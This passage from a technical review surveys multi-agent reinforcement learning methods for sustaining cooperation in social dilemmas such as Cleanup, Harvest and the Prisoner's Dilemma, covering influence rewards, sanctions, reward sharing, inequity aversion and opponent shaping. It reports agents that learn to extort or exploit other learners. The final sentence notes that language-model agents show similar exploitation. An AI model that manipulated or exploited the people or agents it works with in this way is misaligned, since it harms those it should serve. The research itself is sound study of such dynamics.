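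The loop arises because cooperators find each other and leave the pool of available partners, so the remaining agents are more likely to be defectors. Leaving a good partner then does an agent more harm, which gives it another reason to cooperate. However, about a quarter of the agents were still changing partners at each opportunity late in training. Since almost every new partnership opened with defection, that turnover would by itself limit mutual cooperation to about 75 per cent, the level that Russell and colleagues observed.

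Giving agents a separate policy for the second round made things worse. They mostly defected in the first two rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes. A longer hazing period discourages exploitation, but it delays cooperation and gives agents more policies to learn while the other agents are also changing.

### Rewarding agents for influencing each other

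Punishment, reputation and partner choice all reward or penalise particular kinds of behaviour. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave agents an intrinsic reward for changing what others do, without specifying how. Agent $k$ receives

$$r_t^k = \alpha\, e_t^k + \beta\, c_t^k.$$

The first term is the agent's ordinary reward at step $t$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The second is its influence on the other agents, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. Influence is

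$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\, p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde a} p(a_t^j \mid \tilde a, s_t^j)\, p(\tilde a \mid s_t^j) \Big].$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s actions given what $k$ actually did and what $j$ can see. The second averages $j$'s action probabilities over the actions $\tilde a$ that $k$ could have taken instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero if $j$ would have acted the same way whatever $k$ did.

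For example, suppose $k$ steps forward or stands still equally often. If it steps forward, $j$ heads for the apples with probability 0.9, and if it stands still, with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so stepping forward earns an influence of

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

If $k$'s step instead drives $j$ away from the apples with probability 0.9, the influence is still 0.37. The formula therefore rewards an agent equally for guiding another to food and for driving it away.

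In the first version of the method, the training program computed influence directly from the other agents' policies. Influencers had to act first and could influence only agents that did not receive the influence reward. A second version rewarded agents for influencing others through messages. In a third, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used those predictions to estimate its own influence. The agents no longer needed access to one another's policies or rewards, but they still had to see one another's actions. They received the influence reward only when the other agent was in view, because predictions about distant agents were less accurate.

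The table shows the total reward for groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, using the best settings found for each method:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Agents that dislike unequal rewards (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

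Every version did better than ordinary learners, but none beat the earlier method of Hughes and colleagues in both games. The version that can train agents independently was the best in Cleanup and the weakest of the three in Harvest.

In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared outside their view. This helped because agents that clean the river often can't see the results of their work. Simply letting agents see one another's actions also improved their reward, though less than adding the influence reward did.

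Higher total reward in Harvest is weaker evidence of cooperation. In some of Jaques and colleagues' runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, which left more for the others and produced a very high total. They excluded those runs. The influence methods also scored higher when the researchers weighted total reward by how equally the agents shared it, so the gain doesn't seem to come only from some agents getting few apples.

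Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions need not be cooperative. They argue that messages are safer because a listener learns only from its ordinary reward and can ignore messages that don't help it. In their experiments, agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But information that helps one listener can still hurt the group. In Harvest, a message that reveals the last apples in a patch helps the agent that eats them, but eating them destroys the patch for everyone. Jaques and colleagues also note that repeated contact discourages lying, since an unreliable speaker loses its influence, but that this might not hold when agents meet only once.

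### How accuracy can reverse the loop

A small model shows how the same sanctions can restore or destroy cooperation. Many agents play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, and each cooperates with probability $x$. After the game, another randomly chosen agent judges each player's move and identifies it correctly with probability $a$. Only judges that cooperated in that round punish. When one believes a player defected, it reduces that player's payoff by 3 and its own by 0.5.

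An agent's average gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

$$G = -1 + 3x(2a-1) - 0.5\,\big[(1-x)a + x(1-a)\big].$$

Cooperating costs 1 in the game. The second term is the reduction in expected fines, which grows with the number of enforcers and with their accuracy. The last term is the cost of imposing fines, some of them on the wrong agents. At each update, every agent changes its probability of cooperating by $0.1\,G$, staying between 0 and 1. All groups start with 60 per cent cooperation:

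| Moves identified correctly | Cooperation needed for growth | After 5 updates | Final cooperation | Final payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 90% | 52% | 80% | 100% | 2.65 |
| 80% | 67% | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 96% | 26% | 0% | 1.00 |

At 90 per cent accuracy, cooperation earns slightly more than defection at the start. Agents then cooperate more, which adds enforcers and makes defection even less rewarding. At 80 per cent accuracy, defection earns more at the start. Agents cooperate less, so fewer of them enforce the rule, and the remaining deterrent disappears. From this starting point, cooperation grows if accuracy is above about 84 per cent and falls if it is below. Below about 69 per cent, cooperation falls even if almost everyone cooperates at the start.

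A larger fine can make up for poor accuracy, but the agents may not benefit. With a fine of 50 and an accuracy of 60 per cent, the group in the model reaches full cooperation, but each agent is wrongly accused in 40 per cent of rounds. Its average payoff is −17.2, compared with 1 if everyone defected without enforcement.

The model also assumes that every cooperator enforces the rule. Suppose a group at 90 per cent accuracy has reached full cooperation, and agents can then stop punishing while still cooperating. Each agent that stops gains 0.05 in reward per round, because punishing lowers the punisher's reward and mistaken accusations lead to punishment even when nobody defects. Once fewer than about 42 per cent of the agents still punish, defecting becomes the better choice. With perfect accuracy, a fully cooperative group would have nobody to punish, so an agent would gain nothing by stopping.

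## Can changing what agents are rewarded for prevent the breakdown?

Sanctions support cooperation only if enough agents enforce them accurately. A designer can instead change the rewards so that an agent does best by cooperating, even if nobody punishes it for defecting. The simplest change is to make each agent's reward depend partly on the others' rewards.

### How much weight a partner's reward needs

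Suppose each of two agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to the other. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. The agent keeps $s$ of that gain and bears $1-s$ of that loss, so cooperating is better when

$$3(1-s) > s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s < \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Each agent must therefore give its partner's reward more than a third of the weight it gives its own. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) derived the same limit in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, and found that the limit is two thirds in both the Stag Hunt and Chicken.

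In a group of $n$ agents where each cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally among the others, the limit on the share of its own reward each agent can keep becomes $3/(n+2)$. That is 43 per cent in a group of five and 21 per cent in a group of twelve. The limit falls because each agent must still give every other agent's reward a third of the weight it gives its own, and a larger group has more agents to include. If each gift goes to one particular agent instead, agents in a group of any size can keep three quarters of their own reward by sharing the rest only with the agent whose gift they receive, but this requires knowing who affects whom.

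The designer can also give an agent an intrinsic reward for its partner's success, without transferring any reward between them. The threshold is the same, but an agent above it cooperates with everyone, so a selfish newcomer gets 4 and the agent gets 0. Real transfers offer some protection. Suppose an agent gives 40 per cent of its reward to a newcomer that shares nothing. The sharing agent defects, so the newcomer earns 1.6 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. The newcomer therefore cooperates, and the sharing agent keeps 2.4. If the newcomer had shared as well, it would have earned 3.

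This protection disappears in larger groups. If four of five agents keep 30 per cent of their reward and split the rest equally among the others, those four still cooperate. But an agent that shares nothing earns about 5.6 by defecting, compared with 3 if it shared and cooperated too. *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (2018) found the same conflict in simulations. Total reward rose with the number of sharers, but agents that refused to share earned more than those that did. Sharing therefore needs a binding agreement, which Willis and colleagues assume.

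Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much of its own reward each agent in a group of seven PPO agents could keep without reducing the group's total. They first trained the agents without sharing, then increased sharing until the total was statistically as good as the best they found. Agents could keep about 29 per cent in Commons Harvest and 25 per cent in Clean Up. At these levels, each agent weighted every other agent's reward two fifths as much as its own in Harvest and half as much in Clean Up, not far above the third that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires.

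The Harvest figure is more convincing, because total reward nearly doubled, from 295 to 540, when the share of reward agents kept fell from 33 to 29 per cent. The change in Clean Up was gradual, so the threshold there depends more on the statistical cut-off. Agents that started from policies they had learned alone also cooperated with slightly less sharing, so the limit partly reflects how hard it is for agents to escape defection they have already learned.

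In a third game, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Even a selfish agent does best in this game by eating mushrooms that reward everyone, because eating them makes more mushrooms grow. Agents learned this only when the researchers added players one at a time. They had trouble learning about a delayed benefit, and sharing rewards doesn't help with that.

### Why sharing everything can leave agents idle

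If every agent gets an equal share of the total reward, none can gain at the group's expense. But each agent then has to work out its own contribution from a reward that depends on everyone's actions. If the rewards of $n$ agents vary independently and by similar amounts, an agent needs about $n$ times as much experience to detect the same effect of its own action.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described a "lazy agent" problem that can arise when agents share a reward. For example, one agent may learn a useful policy first, and a second agent's exploration then interferes with it. The second agent learns to do nothing because the shared reward falls whenever it tries something. Sunehag and colleagues attribute the problem to partial observability. An agent that cannot see what its teammates are doing may credit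 its own last action for a reward that they produced.

In the seven-agent games, Willis and colleagues got the best results when agents shared just enough of their rewards to make cooperation worthwhile, and somewhat worse results when agents split rewards equally. They suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn what its actions achieve.

An agent that collects no apples may still be helping the group. One of their Clean Up agents became a full-time cleaner, and its reward came entirely from its share of the others' apples. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents trained on the group's total reward also divided the work, with one monopolising the apples while another mostly cleaned. When the group reward is used only for training, as it was there, the cleaner ends up with few apples and no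 share of the others'.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards, based on a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. At each step $t$, agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,B_i^t - \beta\,A_i^t,$$

where $r_i^t$ is the agent's ordinary reward, $B_i^t$ is how far it is behind the others, and $A_i^t$ is how far it is ahead of them. If $e_j^t$ measures how much agent $j$ has earned recently, then

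$$B_i^t = \underset{j\neq i}{\text{average}}\;\max(0,\;e_j^t-e_i^t), \qquad A_i^t = \underset{j\neq i}{\text{average}}\;\max(0,\;e_i^t-e_j^t).$$

The first penalty applies when others earn more than the agent does, and the second when it earns more than they do. Hughes and colleagues call these envy and guilt, as shorthand for the two terms. (Their paper misprints the second penalty by giving both rewards in it the other agent's subscript. The one-step formula earlier in the paper correctly subtracts the other agent's reward from the agent's own. An appendix also swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$.)

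Comparing rewards at a single step would mostly show who happened to eat an apple at that moment. The formula therefore compares smoothed rewards,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly past rewards fade. If $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for about 0.35. The penalties last as long, so even a small weight matters. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Hughes and colleagues found best, an agent that eats one apple while the others eat none loses 0.05 at once and 0.5 in total.

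In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalties change the temptation payoff from 4 to $4-4\beta$ and the sucker's payoff from 0 to $-4\alpha$. Greed disappears when $\beta$ is above one quarter, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt, but fear remains, and envy increases it.

In a larger group, guilty agents can keep cooperating despite a few free-riders. In the five-agent game where each cooperator gives up 1 to give the others 0.75 each, an agent with $\beta = 1$ and no envy does better by cooperating only if at least three of the other four do. One selfish newcomer can therefore earn 4 a round while the four guilty agents earn 2.25 each. If a second selfish agent replaces one of the four, the remaining three do better by defecting.

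### Why each worked in a different game

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to cooperate, and two of them consistently did much of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others. Envy did not help, because it gives agents a reason to fine whoever is ahead, but a fine does not make cleaning more rewarding.

In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined the others as soon as they overharvested. Guilt was a noisier signal because the right amount of restraint depends on the arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. However, the group lost a large part of its reward to fines.

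The two remedies also differ in how they handle selfish agents. A single enforcer can keep four ordinary learners cooperating, but guilt worked only when most or all of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". The evidence is indirect, since cooperation can fail in a mixed group without the selfish members gaining much.

The researchers also tested whether inequity aversion helps by giving agents faster feedback. The harm from stripping a patch comes late, but the penalty for inequality starts at once. When they delayed the intrinsic reward, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest, so the changed payoffs alone can't explain the benefit. But the delay may have misled agents as well as slowed their feedback, because a late penalty may fall on the wrong action, such as cleaning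 that the agent has started in the meantime.

The improvement may also come from extra information, because Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe everyone's smoothed reward at every step. An agent at the river, out of sight of the orchard, can tell from these rewards whether the others are finding apples, so the remedy reduces partial observability as well as changing incentives. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing ordinary learners the same smoothed rewards without giving them the intrinsic reward.

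Inequity-averse agents have done less well in later comparisons. They failed to learn effectively in the four-agent Cleanup game in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*. In the seven-agent Harvest game of Mohamed and colleagues, agents that compared their true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their average total was −1,935. Envy gives an agent a reason to attack any agent that is ahead, even one that has not overharvested.

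### Aiming for a particular split

Social value orientation gives each agent a target for how reward should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the division as an angle and penalised the distance from a target angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right), \qquad U = r - w\,|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta|.$$

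A target of 0° means all the reward should go to the agent itself, 45° means rewards should be equal, and 90° means all the reward should go to the others. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so a group can meet a 45° target while everyone earns very little.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In Cleanup, populations with a uniform target of 45° earned almost nothing, and those with a uniform target of 90° earned 564 per group. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned 1,939. In the uniform 90° populations, a few agents got most of the reward, and some specialised in serving the group whoever they were playing with. Variety was less useful in a version of Harvest, where the uniform 90° populations earned the most, 1,553 against 1,168. The researchers chose the penalty weight $w$ using only 90° agents, so the poor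 results at 45° may partly reflect an unsuitable weight.

### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also learn to reward others directly. This is hard to learn with an ordinary "give reward" action, because the recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from many such rewards. The giver therefore benefits in later episodes, but standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode.

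Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, handled this delay with a method called LIO. Each agent has a separate incentive function, which takes its observation and the others' actions and returns a payment for each of them. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and the recipients update their policies using both their own rewards and the payments.
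2. They play another episode with the updated policies.
3. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward in the second episode, minus a penalty for the payments it made in the first.

In a two-agent Cleanup game, one agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their total reward was close to that of a central learner trained on the joint reward. Late in training, the collector also began to reward cleaning shots that missed, probably because the cleaner rarely missed by then.

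LIO is a form of opponent shaping, and an LIO agent can exploit a newcomer. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The reward an LIO agent gives is also newly created, so the agent doesn't have to earn it first, whereas the agents in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) give away some of their own.

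Gifts can also help when the same outcome is best for every agent but risky to pursue. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) found that selfish agents in such coordination games reached that outcome more often when they could give away some of their reward.

### Combining altruism with fairness

An agent that simply adds its partner's reward to its own doesn't care who gets it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaced the sum with

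$$u = \big(\alpha\, R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R$ is discounted future reward, $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger preference for equality. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the preference for fairness makes the agent's altruism conditional on the other agent's cooperation. Under the paper's Cleanup settings of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, cooperating with a defector is worth 0.67 and mutual defection is worth 1, so the agent defects against a defector. With $\rho = 1$, cooperating with a defector would be worth 2.8, so the agent would let itself be exploited. The agent cooperates with a cooperator in both cases.

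In a two-agent Cleanup game where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs. Both did so in two of ten runs with inequity aversion, and in none with selfish or fully shared rewards. Total reward was 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for shared rewards and 0.14 for inequity aversion. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs.

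The evidence from Harvest is weaker because the main comparison used two agents and one random seed. With five agents, even a strong preference for fairness did not fully prevent the decline in harvests. The agents also tended not to punish free-riders, and the paper includes no test with a selfish newcomer.

### What the agents must observe

Most of these schemes require information about other agents' rewards, at least during training:

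| Reward scheme | Information required | Outcome with a selfish newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts to share reward | Everyone's rewards, to enforce the contract | Refusing to join can pay in larger groups |
| Intrinsic weight on others' rewards | Others' rewards | Exploitable, because cooperation is unconditional |
| Guilt | Everyone's smoothed rewards | A few can free-ride, but more end cooperation |
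| Envy | Everyone's smoothed rewards | Enforcers can fine it, at a cost to the group |
| Social value orientation | Others' smoothed rewards | Agents with a 90° target have no reason to resist |
| Learned incentives (LIO) | Others' actions, plus their policies or their observations and rewards | An ordinary learner was itself exploited |
| Altruism with fairness | Others' rewards | Untested |

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) reduced this requirement for inequity aversion and social value orientation. Each agent sees the smoothed rewards only of the agents in its view, and those agents also pass on their latest estimates for everyone else. The method rescales each agent's smoothed reward relative to the range between that agent's lowest and highest values so far.

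The rescaling matters when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour. In a ten-agent Harvest game, half the agents got 0.5 per apple and half got 1.5. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving, and social value orientation led them to target the high earners when firing. The revised methods removed both problems. But they rely on agents reporting their rewards accurately, so a selfish newcomer could understate its rewards and increase the others' penalty for being ahead.

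Mohamed and colleagues designed agents that have no access to others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies that model to what the others observe and do to estimate their rewards. In the main five-agent Clean Up game, where agents saw the whole map, agents that received the others' true rewards and valued their average produced the most apples, 1,530. However, the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards produced about 12 per cent fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

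Those inequity-averse agents also estimated how much each other agent was likely to earn later. Without this look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems worse off than it is, because its apples have not grown yet. But when Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares, the look-ahead made cooperation break down. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, and cooperation also collapsed when the look-ahead was added to agents that knew the true rewards. An agent was judging the others' prospects from views of different parts of the map, so it was penalized for being ahead based on differences that did not exist.

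In Clean Up, agents with the narrow view kept up their production when they valued the others' average reward and used their estimates only to weight their policy updates. All the agents in a group learned by the same method, so it is unclear how either version would do against a selfish newcomer.

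## Can agents that anticipate each other's learning sustain cooperation?

The LIO agents of Yang and colleagues shaped what other agents learned by giving them rewards. Opponent shaping can also work without such rewards, through how an agent plays. Researchers use the term even when the "opponent" is a partner the agent would like to cooperate with. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first opponent-shaping method for deep reinforcement learning.

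### What LOLA adds to the gradient

An ordinary learner raises its payoff against its partner's current policy. A LOLA agent raises the payoff it expects after its partner's next update, which it assumes will be one ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two policies, $V^1$ and $V^2$ the long-run payoffs, and $\delta$ the agent's own step size. The agent then updates its policy by

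$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The middle term is the ordinary gradient. In the last term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much the agent would gain or lose if its partner's policy changed. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how changing the agent's policy would alter the direction in which its partner learns. Their product is what the agent gains by steering its partner's next update.

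Two memoryless players in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma cannot influence each other's learning. Each player's gradient is −1 whatever the other does, so the extra term is zero. The term matters only if an agent can respond to its partner's moves.

Suppose B is an ordinary learner that cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. A cooperates with probability $a$ after B has cooperated and $d$ after B has defected, so its overall rate of cooperation is $x = qa + (1-q)d$. Without discounting, A averages $1 - x + 3q$ a round and B averages $1 - q + 3x$. B's gradient is

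$$-1 + 3(a-d),$$

so B learns to cooperate once $a$ exceeds $d$ by more than a third. A's ordinary gradient is $-q$ for $a$ and $-(1-q)$ for $d$, which pushes both down. LOLA's extra term adds $3\eta\,(3-a+d)$ to the gradient for $a$ and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for $d$. If all three probabilities start at one half and $\eta = 0.1$, the gradient for $a$ becomes $-0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4$, and the gradient for $d$ becomes $-0.5 - 0.9 = -1.4$. A therefore learns to reward cooperation and punish defection.

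With step sizes of 0.1 for both agents, learning goes as follows:

| Updates | A cooperates after B cooperates | A cooperates after B defects | B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 58% | 22% | 35% | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 66% | 0% | 43% | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 3.34 | 1.98 |
| 23 | 34% | 0% | 100% | 3.66 | 1.01 |

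B first learns to defect, then starts learning to cooperate once A responds differently enough to cooperation and defection. After B cooperates in every round, A gradually reduces its own cooperation to the minimum that keeps B cooperating. By then B earns almost the same as it would from mutual defection. The term that produces reciprocity can therefore also produce exploitation, at least when only one agent uses it.

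### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. Both agents observed the last two moves. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of ordinary learners −1.98. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, LOLA's average fell to −1.17.

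By the paper's measure, LOLA agents with exact gradients played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. The measure seems to overstate tit-for-tat, since it also gives 21 per cent for the ordinary learners, which almost always defected. The payoffs are therefore better evidence of cooperation.

In a further test, an agent scored higher with LOLA than with ordinary learning, whichever method its partner used. Against an ordinary learner it scored −1.28 instead of −1.99, and against a LOLA agent −1.04 instead of −1.54. An agent that anticipated LOLA's own update did no better than one using LOLA.

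The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich used to test amTFT, is harder because cooperating takes several moves. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour, so two agents that take every coin they can reach each average 0.

Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour, but about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This gives the LOLA pair a combined reward of $1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$ per coin, compared with 1 for full cooperation and 0 for indiscriminate collecting.

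### What if the agent is wrong about its partner?

To calculate the extra term, a LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rate. Foerster and colleagues showed that it can estimate the parameters by fitting a model to the partner's observed actions. With this estimate, the share of own-colour coins in the Coin Game fell to about 60 per cent, which lowers the combined reward per coin to 0.2. The estimate therefore preserved only about a third of the gain. Estimating the parameters also requires the agent to see its partner's actions.

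A LOLA agent also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. This mistake did little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a great deal in Chicken. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) used a version of Chicken in which each driver receives −100 for a crash. Each LOLA agent drove straight to make the other swerve, and the pair averaged −85.96, so they crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds.

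### Shaping over many episodes

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, works without information about how its partner learns. It treats each episode of the game as one step in a longer game. After each episode, the partner updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains M-FOS to maximise its total reward over, for example, 100 of the partner's updates. By trial and error, the agent can learn that playing generously in one episode changes its partner's policy in ways that earn the agent more reward later.

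In the two-by-two games, M-FOS still observed both players' policies. In the Coin Game it observed only what had happened in earlier episodes. These are the average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the best training method for M-FOS in each pairing:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
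| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Looking further ahead made the agent much better at exploiting an ordinary learner. LOLA earned more than the learner, but the learner still earned more than it would have with another ordinary learner. M-FOS left the learner worse off than mutual defection would have. It repeatedly encouraged the learner to cooperate, defected, and switched back before the learner had adjusted.

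The result against LOLA is less certain. It comes from M-FOS agents trained by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate policies. When M-FOS agents were trained with PPO instead, they scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

Lu and colleagues also found that M-FOS could learn extortion, a type of strategy that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner fixes the ratio between the two players' gains in its own favour, but its partner still earns more by cooperating than by defecting. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an agent cooperates half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The agent's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is then five times its partner's, whatever the partner does. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns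 it 1.5 a round instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the extortioner earns 3.5.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS exploited a PPO learner, scoring 44.26 to the learner's −24.62. Two M-FOS agents cooperated when paired with each other, scoring 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two PPO learners. To get this cooperation, the researchers first trained each M-FOS agent against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents.

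### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation of why that order works. An agent trained against ordinary learners has an incentive to leave mutual defection because it can earn more by extorting them. When two such extortioners meet, each responds to cooperation with more cooperation. This gives both a reason to cooperate more, so their policies move from extortion towards cooperation.

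Learning-aware agents needed both ordinary and learning-aware partners to reach cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In mixed groups, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other, but groups of learning-aware agents alone stayed in mutual defection. Without ordinary learners that update between episodes, an agent never sees how its behaviour changes what a partner learns.

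The same account explains a limit of LOLA. When a LOLA agent anticipates only a few of its partner's updates, the partner it models stays close to the real one, which is also a shaper. As the agent looks further ahead, the modeled partner becomes an ordinary learner that it can extort. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but when they looked further, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. A new ordinary learner trained against one of the agents that had looked 20 updates ahead ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

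A COALA-PG agent observes only its own history, but keeps that history across many episodes. The method also corrects for how partners learn from batches. If a partner averages over $B$ parallel episodes before updating, one action has only about $1/B$ of the influence on that update, but the update affects all $B$ episodes that follow, so COALA-PG counts the later rewards from all of them.

When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of recurrent network with M-FOS's learning rule, which lacks the correction, the whole group defected. They suggest that M-FOS agents cooperated in the earlier study because that study used small policies and exact payoffs. They also tested COALA-PG over five runs in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup. When paired with each other, COALA-PG agents split the cleaning more evenly and fired at each other less than agents trained by other methods.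 They extorted ordinary learners by leaving them more of the cleaning, but those learners still earned more than they did when paired with agents trained by other methods.

### Inferring a partner within one episode

An agent with memory can adapt to its partner during an episode without changing its network's parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether this adaptation could replace the ordinary learners. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent receives a reward of 1 per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each agent played half its 100-round episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. It saw both players' moves and its own rewards, but wasn't told which kind of partner it had.

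Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, in ten runs with each of two learning methods. To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each one and adapt to it within the episode.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
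3. They trained two extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

The third step was less reliable with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. Some A2C pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

Cooperation disappeared when each agent was told its partner's strategy at the start. The agent then didn't need to infer anything from its partner's moves, so the partner couldn't influence it by cooperating. Here too, hiding information helped the group. The same happened when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, though for one of the two methods they also changed the initial training data. They tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player's moves were hidden.

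A computer can also search for a learning rule that doesn't need access to the partner. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network, DUOS, to update an agent's policy using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. They trained it against copies of itself, ordinary learners and fixed strategies.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUOS agents ended up cooperating in 99.8 per cent of rounds. Against an ordinary learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4 per cent of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. When the researchers froze DUOS's final policy, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent. The exploitation therefore depended on DUOS changing its policy as the learner learned. Restricting what a shaping agent can observe does not prevent extortion. *Opponent Shaping in LLM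 Agents* (2025) reports similar exploitation by language models.

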